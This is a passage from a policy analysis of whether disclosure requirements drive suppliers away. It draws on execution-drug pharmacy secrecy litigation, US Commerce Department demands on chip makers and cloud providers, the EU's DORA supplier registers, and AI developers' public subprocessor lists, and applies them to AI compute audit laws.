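Missouri replaced the Tulsa pharmacy within weeks and gave the new one the code name M7. Two Mississippi prisoners, Richard Jordan and Ricky Chase, demanded M7's name in a later case. They were challenging their state's three-drug method and wanted to show that Mississippi could use pentobarbital instead. Missouri's prison director swore that M7 would quit if Missouri named it, but a trial judge rejected this as hearsay because no one seemed to have asked M7. The appeals court at first agreed, on September 2, 2016, that the claim was speculative.

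M7 learned of the demand for its name only that day, according to its *Motion to Intervene* (2016), filed six days later. M7 said it feared physical and financial retribution, and it claimed a First Amendment right to anonymity. It also swore it would stop selling execution drugs to anyone if it had to be named. In October the court reversed itself.

In *In re Missouri Department of Corrections* (2016), the Eighth Circuit reasoned that the prisoners could win only by identifying an alternative method that was actually available to Mississippi. The court concluded that M7, Missouri's pentobarbital supplier, would stop selling if it was identified, so its name could not help the prisoners show that pentobarbital was available. It also found that Missouri would lose its supply if M7 was named, and that this outweighed whatever the prisoners might learn. The judges added that this held "even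 if M7's fears are unfounded", because M7 had said it would stop selling.

This lets a supplier win secrecy by threatening to leave. M7 had an obvious reason to make the threat, and it risked nothing if the court believed it. The court didn't test whether M7 would have left. There was some reason to doubt it, since M7 claimed to sell the drugs for its political views on the death penalty and not for money. But the threat was plausible, because the Woodlands and Tulsa pharmacies had left after being exposed.

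The prisoners' lawyers had offered a protective order that would keep the information out of public court files, according to the MacArthur Justice Center. The judges rejected this partly because M7 had not promised to keep selling under such an order. Of these cases, this ruling therefore comes closest to supporting the objection to auditor-only disclosure. But no one asked M7 on the record whether it would accept disclosure to a few lawyers sworn to secrecy, and its declaration did not distinguish such disclosure from publication.

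In February 2018, BuzzFeed News' *Missouri Fought For Years To Hide Where It Got Its Execution Drugs* cited two anonymous sources who identified M7, the state's supplier, as Foundation Care, a pharmacy near St. Louis. Centene, a health insurer that had bought the pharmacy four months earlier, responded that Foundation Care would never provide drugs for executions (KBIA, 2018). Centene also said the pharmacy had supplied none under its ownership, so the naming produced a public pledge but may not have ended any sales. The pledge still meant Missouri could not go back to its old supplier.

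### The Texas ruling on threats

The pharmacy that replaced the Woodlands pharmacy as Texas's supplier stayed anonymous. Three lawyers for death-row prisoners asked for its name in 2014. A trial judge ordered Texas to tell only two condemned men and their lawyers, and an appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court of Texas paused the order the same day. The lawyers' wider request for the name continued until April 2019, when that court ruled for the state in *Texas Department of Criminal Justice v. Levin*.

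The case depended on an exception to the state's public records law for information that would create "a substantial threat of physical harm". The lower appeals court took this to mean that harm had to be more likely than not, but the Supreme Court read "substantial" as describing how serious the threatened harm is, not how likely it is. It also held that lost business and damage to property don't count, even if a supplier really faces them.

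That excluded most of Texas's evidence. The messages to the Woodlands pharmacy were angry but contained no threats of violence, and the only protest there was peaceful and lasted about 45 minutes. A blog post included an animation of an exploding head, which the judges thought probably meant "my mind is blown".

The decisive evidence was an email a professor had sent to the Tulsa pharmacy. He advised it to improve its security because "it only takes one fanatic with a truckload of fertilizer" to do serious damage, a reference to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The head of the Texas state police considered this a serious threat and concluded that naming the current supplier would put people in danger. The court deferred to him and to a retired Secret Service agent the state had hired. The professor had since explained that he meant to warn the pharmacy, and called his own belief in the danger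 "conjectural".

The ruling protected the supplier for safety reasons, which were not why the Woodlands pharmacy had quit. When Lavoi withdrew, his messages to the state did not mention violence or physical safety. A rule that allows secrecy only for safety won't necessarily stop withdrawals, because a supplier may leave over bad publicity alone. The redaction rules in the Illinois audit law leave a similar gap for hosting providers that mainly fear embarrassment.

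### What the secrecy laws hide, and whether supply recovered

Texas changed its law before the ruling. Since 2015 the state has kept secret the identity of anyone who makes, transports, tests, buys, prescribes or supplies drugs for an execution. The change wasn't retroactive, so it didn't apply to the 2014 request.

Other states have gone further. A Mississippi bill in 2015 would have kept suppliers' names out of lawsuits and let people sue anyone who leaked them. South Carolina made disclosure a crime, according to the ACLU of South Carolina, which sued over the law. In Missouri, even the lawyer who defended the state's executions told a federal judge that he didn't know who the supplier M7 was.

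States can keep identities secret and still disclose other information. Indiana's law hides who supplies the drugs but not what they cost. Officials refused to reveal the price, arguing that it could identify the supplier, but a judge ruled in early 2026 that a redacted invoice would have been enough, according to Indiana Public Media's *Judge rules that Indiana improperly withheld information about the cost of executions* (2026). In Georgia, members of the execution team testified remotely with their cameras off, and officials sought to disguise their voices, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Lets Lethal Injection Continue Despite Pain Claims*. The trial judge accepted that this made it harder to assess their honesty.

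Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike in September 2026, but she survived two doses of pentobarbital, and her lawyers want to examine the leftover vials. The state argues that redacting the labels may not hide its supplier's identity, and told a judge in November that the supplier feared being identifiable even then. The lawyers say they want to find out how the supplier labelled and stored the drug, not to identify the supplier publicly.

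Supply recovered in some states. South Carolina's prison director swore that he and his staff had made more than 1,300 contacts since 2013 in search of drugs and found a supplier only after the state passed its secrecy law in 2023, according to PBS. Missouri executed 17 people with Foundation Care's drugs, and Texas bought from Rite-Away for at least four years. Mississippi's highest court ruled 7–2 for secrecy in 2017, according to JURIST's *Mississippi Supreme Court rules drugs used in executions can remain undisclosed* (2017). By 2021 the state had execution drugs again, the Jackson Free Press reported.

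Secrecy laws had less success in Ohio and Idaho. Ohio's governor halted executions in 2020 because officials couldn't find drugs, according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*. Idaho passed its law in 2022 but still had so much trouble getting drugs that it authorised the firing squad a year later. Secrecy may therefore help a willing supplier to sell, but it can't make manufacturers want to. States executed 47 people in 2025, the most in over a decade, yet many still struggled to buy the drugs, according to Utah Public Radio's *Supreme Court prohibits Alabama from using nitrogen gas for execution* (2026).

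Some states now pay much more. Missouri paid Foundation Care $7,178.88 for enough pentobarbital for two executions, or about $3,600 a dose. Indiana paid $100,000 for two doses used in 2025, roughly 14 times as much per dose. *This State Is Spending More on Lethal Injections* (Blau, 2026) reports that Georgia has paid at least one contractor more than $1.1 million for work on its lethal injections since the start of the pandemic, and has carried out one execution in that time. Scarcity probably explains much of this, and suppliers may also be charging more because they risk exposure. But the Rite-Away pharmacist told NPR that he charged only $200 or $300 a bottle, even though prison staff told him he could ask for more.

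### The arguments over secrecy

Fan defends secrecy by pointing out that executions continued despite the campaigns against suppliers. States that lost a reliable source bought drugs from doubtful dealers abroad or tried new combinations at short notice, and lawmakers in several states proposed bringing back the firing squad. She argues that naming licensed pharmacies therefore increases the risk of a painful death. She thinks the state should keep the supplier's name confidential but reveal which drugs it will use, early enough for the prisoner's lawyers to challenge them.

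Defenders also point to the danger to suppliers. A lawyer for the Texas prison department said it was "not a question of if, but when" Reprieve's campaigns would lead to violence. No one appears to have attacked any of the named pharmacies, however. The appeals judge Kermit Bye, dissenting in the Missouri case, called the claims of danger "largely unsupported". According to The Texas Tribune, a lawyer for the Texas prisoners' side told the court that Greenpark met only peaceful protests after it was exposed. The absence of violence at a handful of pharmacies doesn't prove that there was no risk, but it suggests that hate mail and lost customers are much more likely.

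The strongest argument against secrecy is that it concealed inspectors' findings against the suppliers. Federal inspectors had classed Foundation Care as a "high-risk" pharmacy in 2013 and found practices that could contaminate its drugs. Missouri's lawyer, who had chosen the pharmacy, testified that he had asked whether anyone had filed professional complaints against it, but declined to say whether anyone had. Texas inspectors cited Rite-Away more than a dozen times over a decade. The Texas Observer's *State-Sanctioned Secrecy Shields Texas’ Death Penalty Machine from Scrutiny* reports that health officials also cited Greenpark repeatedly, including for forging quality control documents.

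This weakens Fan's argument, because a licence turned out to be poor evidence that a pharmacy was safe. It doesn't prove that the drugs were bad, and journalists found no test showing that they were. Still, prisoners' lawyers could have used the inspection records in court if they had known which pharmacy to look up.

Secrecy has also made it easier for officials to make mistakes. Oklahoma executed a man with the wrong drug in 2015, and a grand jury found that secrecy had "contributed greatly" to the error. In Florida, prison records showed that officials used an expired sedative in four executions in 2025 and gave the wrong doses in two. When a prisoner's lawyers asked for more records, the state's highest court refused, citing secrecy laws. Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court called this a "Catch-22", because prisoners need the records to show they have a case, according to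 Davis Vanguard's *Sotomayor Raises Alarm over Florida Execution Secrecy* (2026).

The Florida records revealed the errors without naming a supplier, but in Missouri the supplier's name was needed to find its inspection history. AI audits may likewise need names for some checks and not others. An auditor could check a data centre's entry logs under a code name, but would need the host's real name to find out whether it had suffered earlier break-ins or lied to another customer.

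Secrecy can also hurt suppliers further up the supply chain. In early 2018 Akorn, then the only company allowed to make pentobarbital in the United States, required its distributors to promise not to sell it for executions. *Making Executioners out of Pharmacists*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, argues that secrecy laws undermine manufacturers' efforts to control how people use their products. A chip maker that restricts who may use its chips could have a similar complaint if a cloud provider's customers stayed hidden.

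### How far the comparison with compute suppliers goes

These cases confirm part of the objection that naming suppliers drives them away. Selling drugs to a prison was legal, but the pharmacies stopped because being known for it was a liability. A small compute host could face similar pressure if its other tenants or its lenders disliked AI developers. Like M7, it might also learn too late that someone had asked for its name, because the Illinois Act doesn't require anyone to tell it.

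Selling execution drugs, however, brings in far less money than hosting an AI developer can. A blogger put the Woodlands sale at $2,800. Rite-Away charged Texas less than $100,000 in total over several years, and Foundation Care received a little over $135,000 for 17 executions. A host earning $1 million from a developer would make about seven times what Foundation Care did. Even modest damage to a pharmacy's reputation could exceed its profit on the sales, and a supplier would be expected to leave in that case. A host with a lease like Hut 8's could receive a great deal of hate mail and still have a financial reason to stay.

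Supplying executions also carries much more stigma than supplying AI developers. Pharmacists are supposed to heal people, and opponents of the death penalty told Lavoi that he was guilty of murder. Some people object to AI companies just as fiercely, but cloud companies usually boast about having a large AI developer as a customer. A host would be closer to the pharmacies' position if its customer's model had been involved in a disaster, or if most of its neighbours opposed AI.

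The pharmacies known to have left did so after the press, campaigners or the general public learned their names. In both states where judges ordered disclosure to a few lawyers, higher courts blocked the order, so no one found out whether the supplier would have stayed. Those lawyers were also trying to stop the executions that the drugs were for, and had to question outsiders who didn't know the pharmacy's role. An AI auditor has no comparable reason to want the supply to end and can usually question the developer or the host directly. M7's declaration is the best evidence that a supplier might leave over narrow disclosure, but it came from a company that had a few thousand dollars at stake per sale and was trying to win a court case.

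## US demands that chip makers and cloud firms name their customers

The US Commerce Department has asked chip makers and cloud companies who their customers are, whereas the execution-drug cases involved state officials who fought to hide their suppliers. The companies were in much the same position as an AI developer whose auditor asks for its suppliers' names, because an outsider wanted the names of customers they had promised to keep confidential.

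### The request of September 2021

A worldwide chip shortage had stopped car production lines, and officials wanted to find the bottlenecks and any hoarding. On September 24 the department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). The department asked chip companies about their stocks, delivery times and backlogs, and for the top three customers and each one's share of sales for the products with the largest backlogs. It asked chip buyers to explain any broken delivery promises and suggested including details such as the supplier.

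Answers were voluntary and due by November 8, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the White House might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand companies' records. The government could use such powers on foreign chip makers with US operations, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* (Shepardson, 2022).

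The department promised not to publish confidential business information if a company marked the confidential pages, cited a legal basis for keeping them secret and filed a second, public version. These rules protected customers' names from competitors and journalists, but the government would still have them.

That didn't satisfy the chip makers. Sylvia Fang, general counsel of TSMC, which held more than half of the contract chipmaking market, told reporters that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economy ministry said that the country's chip makers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An individual investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments.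 South Korea's trade ministry said it was concerned about the scope of the request.

A source quoted in eeNews Analog gave a commercial reason for the chip makers' reluctance. If everything the department wanted leaked, a client could easily play one chip maker off against another. An analyst there also attributed the reluctance of Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory-chip makers, to "geopolitical risks". Both sold to Chinese companies, so they may have worried that Washington would use a customer list for more than fixing the shortage. Auditors, unlike governments, rarely have another use for a supplier's name.

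### What the companies handed over

On the day of the deadline, Raimondo said the heads of all the major chip producers had assured her they would comply, Bloomberg reported. The companies sent data, but several left out information about their customers. TSMC submitted three documents containing no "customer-specific information", according to Caixin Global (2021). Samsung said it had disclosed nothing about customers because of "contractual obligations", and that it had consulted the Commerce Department first. SK Hynix said only that it had provided information in line with maintaining its clients' trust.

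China Daily (2021), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that more than 30 companies and some universities had responded by the deadline. It said that all the companies had reportedly withheld information about customers and production volumes, and that TSMC had left most of the form blank. The government's website carried only the public versions, so companies may have given more in confidential ones. However, the statements from TSMC and Samsung show that neither company named its customers in either version.

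The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022) summarised more than 150 responses. Buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, and the main bottleneck was factory capacity. The summary identified the types of chip in shortest supply but named no company's customers.

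Raimondo told reporters that "in a few instances" the department hadn't got what it needed and would go company by company to get it, Shepardson reported. She wouldn't say which companies had fallen short. She also said the survey showed no evidence of hoarding, but it lacked many customers' names and so was poorly suited to finding any. She left open the possibility of legal compulsion, but there is no sign that the government used it.

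### Whether anyone left

No chip maker is known to have left the US market or dropped a customer because of the request. Samsung withheld its customers' names, and two weeks after the deadline it chose Taylor, Texas, for a new $17 billion plant.

Leaving the US market would have been very expensive. Three of TSMC's five largest customers were American, and Apple alone accounted for a quarter of its sales. The companies could instead answer the easy questions and skip the sensitive ones at little risk. An AI developer that doesn't want to name its hosting provider might do the same with an auditor.

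The case is weaker evidence about what happens after disclosure, because the companies known to have objected did not name any customers. These events don't show whether some customers would have complained or moved orders elsewhere if the government had forced TSMC to list them.

Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but that exception didn't cover Samsung because the questionnaire was voluntary. The Illinois audit right creates a legal duty, so a developer with an ordinary clause in its hosting contract could probably show the contract to an auditor without breaching it.

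### Subsidies with conditions

In early 2023 the Commerce Department published the conditions for $39 billion in subsidies that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had set aside for chip manufacturing in the United States. Applicants had to submit detailed financial forecasts, and the department's guidance gave examples with figures for capacity, prices and yields (the share of usable chips on each wafer). Recipients would have to open their records to officials checking how they spent the money, and those receiving more than $150 million would have to share with the government some of any profit far above their forecasts.

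Chip makers guard their yield data closely, and South Korea's government complained that the conditions could expose trade secrets. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in March 2023 that some of them were unacceptable. In late 2024 TSMC still accepted an award of up to $6.6 billion, Samsung up to $4.7 billion and SK Hynix up to $458 million.

The protests were therefore a poor guide to what the companies would do. Some of the objections were probably bargaining, and officials may have softened the terms in private negotiations. The episode also suggests that a company reluctant to disclose will often do so if paid enough, as the rule for when a supplier leaves implies. But the conditions mostly concerned the companies' own finances rather than anyone's identity, and an audited developer's supplier gets no subsidy for accepting the audit.

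### Identifying foreign cloud customers

Cloud companies came next. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, published in January 2024, would have made US cloud providers check who their foreign customers were. KYC stands for "know your customer", a duty that banks already have. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and the names of the people who ultimately owned or controlled it. Accounts held and owned entirely by Americans would have been exempt, so the rule would have had little effect on OpenAI's or Anthropic's dealings with their suppliers.

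Most of the names would have stayed with the provider. It would have kept the records for at least two years after an account closed, restricted which employees could see them, and sent the department a yearly certificate describing its procedures. The certificate would have included the number of customers and a list of foreign resellers, but not a list of ordinary customers.

Providers would have had to report a customer by name when they knew that a foreign person's deal could lead to the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have been due within 15 days and would have had to estimate the number of operations in the training run and describe how the customer protected the model's weights. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and willful violations could mean prison.

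In one of the department's examples, Corporation A trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a building owned by Corporation C, a hosting provider. Only A has to report, and the required contents of the report don't include C's name, so a host in Hut 8's position could have gone unmentioned.

Cloud trade groups feared that foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere that asked fewer questions. This is the reverse of the withdrawal objection, in which suppliers leave their customers. The department seems to have taken the concern seriously, since officials would have had to weigh any competitive disadvantage for US providers before banning customers from a particular country. But Microsoft had itself proposed in 2023 that operators of AI data centres should have to know their customers.

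Under the proposal, a US provider would have had to end its relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days if the reseller failed to check its customers and didn't fix the problem. Governments sometimes want suppliers to leave, so in a tally of departures after a disclosure rule, those exits would have to be counted separately from the ones that disclosure caused.

### Reporting large models and clusters

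The second proposal applied to American companies as well. Under the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published that September, companies would have notified the Commerce Department every quarter if they planned either of two things in the next six months:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
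- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits a second

A cluster would need 100,000 chips to meet the threshold if each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, or fewer if it used newer, faster chips. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. SpaceX's Colossus 1, with more than 200,000 chips, would almost certainly have qualified, while a small host with a few thousand chips would have been far below the threshold. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

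After a company notified the department, the department would have sent it questions about its models, safety tests and security, including who possessed each model's weights and how they were protected. The executive order behind the proposal also called for companies to report the location of each large cluster. The answers could therefore have revealed a cloud provider's customers or a developer's suppliers, although the proposal did not explicitly require companies to name either.

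The department expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If there were 15 of them, each would have spent about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's work. At $500 an hour, that is about $167,000 a year, a trivial sum for a company with a 100,000-chip cluster. That expense would not have driven anyone away, so any serious objection had to be about how the answers would be used or who would see them.

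The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Suppliers get a weaker promise under the Illinois Act, where protection depends on what the developer arranges with its auditor. The department admitted that the data would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. For comments on the proposal itself, it advised companies to print the public version and scan it, because people make mistakes when they redact digital files. For example, Pima County failed to remove Amazon's name from a one-page document.

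By then the department had already used the same law to compel answers, sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies that were developing or planning the largest models. There is no report that any of them lost a supplier as a result, and compute contracts grew enormously afterward. But the answers were secret and most of the large suppliers were already well known, so this is only mild evidence that suppliers will tolerate confidential reporting to a regulator.

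President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting proposal on his first day back in office in January 2025. The customer-identification proposal also rested on an order Trump signed in 2021, at the end of his first term. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule.

### SB 1047's duties on compute providers

California came close to regulating compute providers directly with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, but it also covered anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer bought enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have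 needed to be able to shut down the computers the customer was using.

SB 1047 would thus have required compute providers to oversee their own customers. In vetoing the bill, Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. His stated reasons didn't mention compute providers. The state laws that followed, including California's SB 53 in 2025, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Act, regulate developers but not compute providers. A supplier that disliked scrutiny was better off under these laws than it would have been under SB 1047.

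### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department has since returned to the issue of data centres' customers through export controls. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold.

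The department has also made it riskier to withhold customers' names, as TSMC did in 2021 without losing anything. If a foreign data centre won't or can't supply enough information to show that it complies, officials will presume that the exporter knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives chip sellers a strong reason to refuse the sale, so a data centre in Malaysia that withholds its customers' names may get no more chips.

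WilmerHale doubts that the department has the legal authority for all of this, because the department used to advise that selling computing power was not an export and had sought a new law that Congress never passed. The rule also applies beyond the direct customer. Data centres in Singapore will have to check who ultimately owns their clients, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

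Investors expect the rule to hurt Southeast Asian data-centre companies, whose shares fell sharply the day after the announcement. In Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, an analyst at MBSB Research predicted that sites serving established American cloud companies would cope better than those with Chinese customers or opaque arrangements for renting out chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that Nvidia had already told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

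Some operators will probably drop Chinese customers. That would be weak evidence about the effect of disclosure, because operators need a licence to keep serving these customers whether or not the customers' names are already public. Data centres that already provide them with significant computing power have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

American developers that rent abroad may notice a smaller change. Exporters now have a reason to ask a foreign data centre to name all its tenants, so a chip seller could learn that Anthropic or OpenAI rents space there long before an Illinois auditor does.

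## European registers and public lists of cloud suppliers

TSMC and Samsung could keep their customers' names from the US Commerce Department in 2021 because answering was voluntary. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required European banks, insurers and investment firms since January 17, 2025 to keep a register of their suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) and give it to their supervisors. Lawmakers wanted to protect the financial system from outages at technology companies that many banks use, according to The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

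DORA closely parallels an AI audit law because it requires customers to name their suppliers to outsiders who must keep the names secret. It is also a large test, covering roughly 19,000 financial firms. That estimate is based on the 3,383 major technology incidents that firms reported in 2025, an average of 0.18 each, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*.

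### What goes in the register

The law requires a firm to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and mark those that support "critical or important functions" (EUR-Lex). The European Commission (2024) issued standard templates for the registers. The templates cover subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, and ICT services include rented hardware (Springlex, 2024).

Suppose a bank pays a small software firm to process its payments, and the software runs on Microsoft's cloud. The bank would enter the software firm in its register and, because payments are a critical function, it would also have to enter Microsoft, even if it had no contract with Microsoft. In the Nueces County chain, the same approach could identify Hut 8 as well as Lambda.

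According to the European Banking Authority, firms submit their registers once a year, and their national authority can ask for them at other times. Firms must also tell the authority about planned contracts for critical functions, so supervisors can learn a supplier's name before it starts work.

### How supervisors pick critical providers

Supervisors collected the first registers in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the three EU-level regulators for banking, insurance and securities markets, used them to identify the suppliers whose loss would most harm the financial system. They had to consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors, and how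 hard it would be to replace.

The European Supervisory Authorities give a supplier they consider critical six weeks to respond, then publish its name. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published on November 18, 2025, includes 19 companies. Among them are the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, along with IBM, SAP and several telecoms and consulting firms. Equinix and InterXion, which rent out data-centre space, are also on the list, but no neoclouds are.

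The list names suppliers but not their customers. Anyone can see that European finance depends on Equinix, but only supervisors can see which banks use it. The objection that suppliers will withdraw is about the link between a supplier and a particular customer.

A supplier that isn't on the list may apply to join it, which suggests that lawmakers didn't see designation as only a burden.

### Audit rights and inspections

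DORA requires more of suppliers than the Illinois audit law does. Every ICT contract must state the countries or regions where the supplier will provide the service and process data, and must oblige the supplier to cooperate with the customer's supervisors. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also give the financial firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" and let them copy important documents on site. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the parties may agree on another form of assurance.

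Contracts for critical functions must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the customer moves elsewhere. This raises X, the cost of leaving in the rule for when a supplier leaves, because the supplier can't quit at once.

Designated suppliers also face direct oversight. One of the three regulators becomes the supplier's "Lead Overseer" and can inspect its data centres and demand contracts, security reports and information about subcontractors. A supplier that doesn't comply can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million in all. The supplier also pays for its oversight through a fee proportional to its turnover.

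These powers are weaker outside the EU. The Lead Overseer can inspect a site in the United States only if the supplier consents and the US authorities don't object. Otherwise, it has to rely on the documents it has. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported doubts in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* about how much control regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. A supplier could therefore keep its European customers while refusing inspections of its American sites.

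The strongest sanction is a last resort: authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with a designated supplier that hasn't dealt with a serious risk. As under the US cloud proposal, the supplier would be forced out rather than choosing to leave.

### Secrecy duties on supervisors

Current and former staff of a national supervisor, and the auditors and experts it hires, must keep confidential information secret unless EU or national law allows them to share it. In Illinois, by contrast, secrecy depends mostly on the terms the developer sets.

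DORA's secrecy rule has gaps, though. It doesn't mention auditors a bank hires, so the supplier would have to rely on its contract with the bank for confidentiality. The Lead Overseer must also normally announce publicly when a designated supplier ignores its recommendations without an adequate explanation, but it may hold back if publicity would do disproportionate damage.

### Whether suppliers left, charged more or resisted

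No public report describes a supplier leaving the European financial sector because of the registers or the list. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, found that the list mostly confirmed what firms expected and that few commentators thought it would affect the market. Suppliers' failures caused roughly 980 major incidents in 2025, about 29% of the total, so financial firms were still relying on outside technology.

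Supervisors seem more worried about firms being unable to leave their suppliers. In a summary of the regulators' annual report, PwC Legal (2026) advised firms that depend on a few designated providers to expect questions about their exit plans and how easily they could replace those providers.

Financial firms may use a designated company based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. Lawmakers took the risk of losing suppliers seriously and required the Commission to review this rule by January 2028, including whether services from outside the EU are still available to European firms. The 12 months for the companies designated in November 2025 ended last month, with no report that a bank had to drop one of them. The rule probably had little effect on these companies, since companies of this size usually had European subsidiaries already.

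DORA's effect on cloud prices is harder to judge. Its oversight fees and mandatory audits give suppliers a reason to charge more, but prices also change for many other reasons, and no one appears to have published a survey that isolates the effect of DORA.

There is better evidence that suppliers resist some of the terms. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, written by lawyers who have spent several years helping suppliers respond to European financial firms' contract demands, advises suppliers to learn the limits of what the rules require. That suggests suppliers argue about how much they must accept before signing.

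The United Kingdom has a similar scheme. The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. Form3, a payments technology company, said it welcomed the designation and the extra oversight, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Companies tend to be polite about their regulators, so this is weak evidence that Form3 was happy to be named. But Form3 also used the occasion to advertise that its systems keep payments moving when a cloud provider fails, so being named may have helped it win customers.

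These cases mostly test whether suppliers will accept the cost of being audited (C in the rule for when a supplier leaves). They are a poor test of L, the loss from being known as a supplier, because few companies would be embarrassed to be known as a bank's supplier. A host that feared hackers or angry neighbours would have more to lose if people learned that it housed an AI developer's model.

DORA is also a poor guide to how small suppliers respond. If a small software firm refused a bank's new terms in 2024, the bank would have replaced it and left it out of the 2025 register. Supervisors had no earlier register to compare with, so they couldn't have noticed its absence. Even comparing the 2025 and 2026 registers wouldn't show why a supplier had disappeared.

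### AI developers in the banks' registers

DORA may already be giving European officials the names of AI developers' suppliers. On July 31, 2026, the three regulators issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI models. It placed no new legal duties on AI developers, Mondaq reported, but developers can expect their financial customers to ask harder questions about security and subcontractors.

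If a bank used Claude in a critical function, its register would have to list Anthropic and probably the cloud provider running the model for the bank. The contract would also have to give the bank and its supervisor audit rights over Anthropic. European supervisors could therefore learn some suppliers' names well before the first Illinois audit in 2028. But they would see only the suppliers behind services that banks buy, so a data centre that Anthropic used purely for training would probably not appear.

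### The public lists of OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers already list some of their suppliers on their websites because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's permission to pass the data to a subcontractor, or subprocessor. If the customer has given general permission in advance, the company must tell the customer about any new subprocessor so that the customer can object. The GDPR doesn't require a public list, but a web page is an easy way to inform thousands of customers at once.

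The table shows the main cloud providers on OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists and whether the EU has designated them. It relies on OpenAI's current list and on copies of both lists from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. The ConductAtlas (2026) copy of Anthropic's list dates from July 21, and its copy of OpenAI's entry for Amazon is undated.

| Cloud provider | On OpenAI's list | On Anthropic's list | Designated under DORA |
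|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle | Yes | No | Yes |
| CoreWeave | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic also lists a Palantir cloud service that it uses for government customers. OpenAI names the countries where each provider processes data. For CoreWeave, a large neocloud, these include Norway, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Anthropic gives the location of its three main cloud providers only as "worldwide". It tells customers they can subscribe to updates about where it and its subprocessors operate.

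Being on a list doesn't seem to have driven cloud providers away. Google joined OpenAI's list in July 2025, although the two compete. They had finalised their deal in May, and Reuters had reported it in June from an unnamed source, according to The Star's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). Google is still on the list, and OpenAI's *Ad Tools Sub-Processor List* (2026) names it for a second group of products.

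Microsoft's role has also grown. The April version of OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025) gave 16 countries where Microsoft processed customers' data, and the current list gives 23. However, these suppliers are large companies with a great deal of money at stake, and their work for OpenAI was already widely known.

Neoclouds appear on other companies' lists too. Cloudflare (2025), which helps websites run faster and more securely, listed the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius as suppliers for its AI service. The same public page lists Anthropic and OpenAI, which Cloudflare also uses. So for some mid-sized compute suppliers, being named by a customer is routine.

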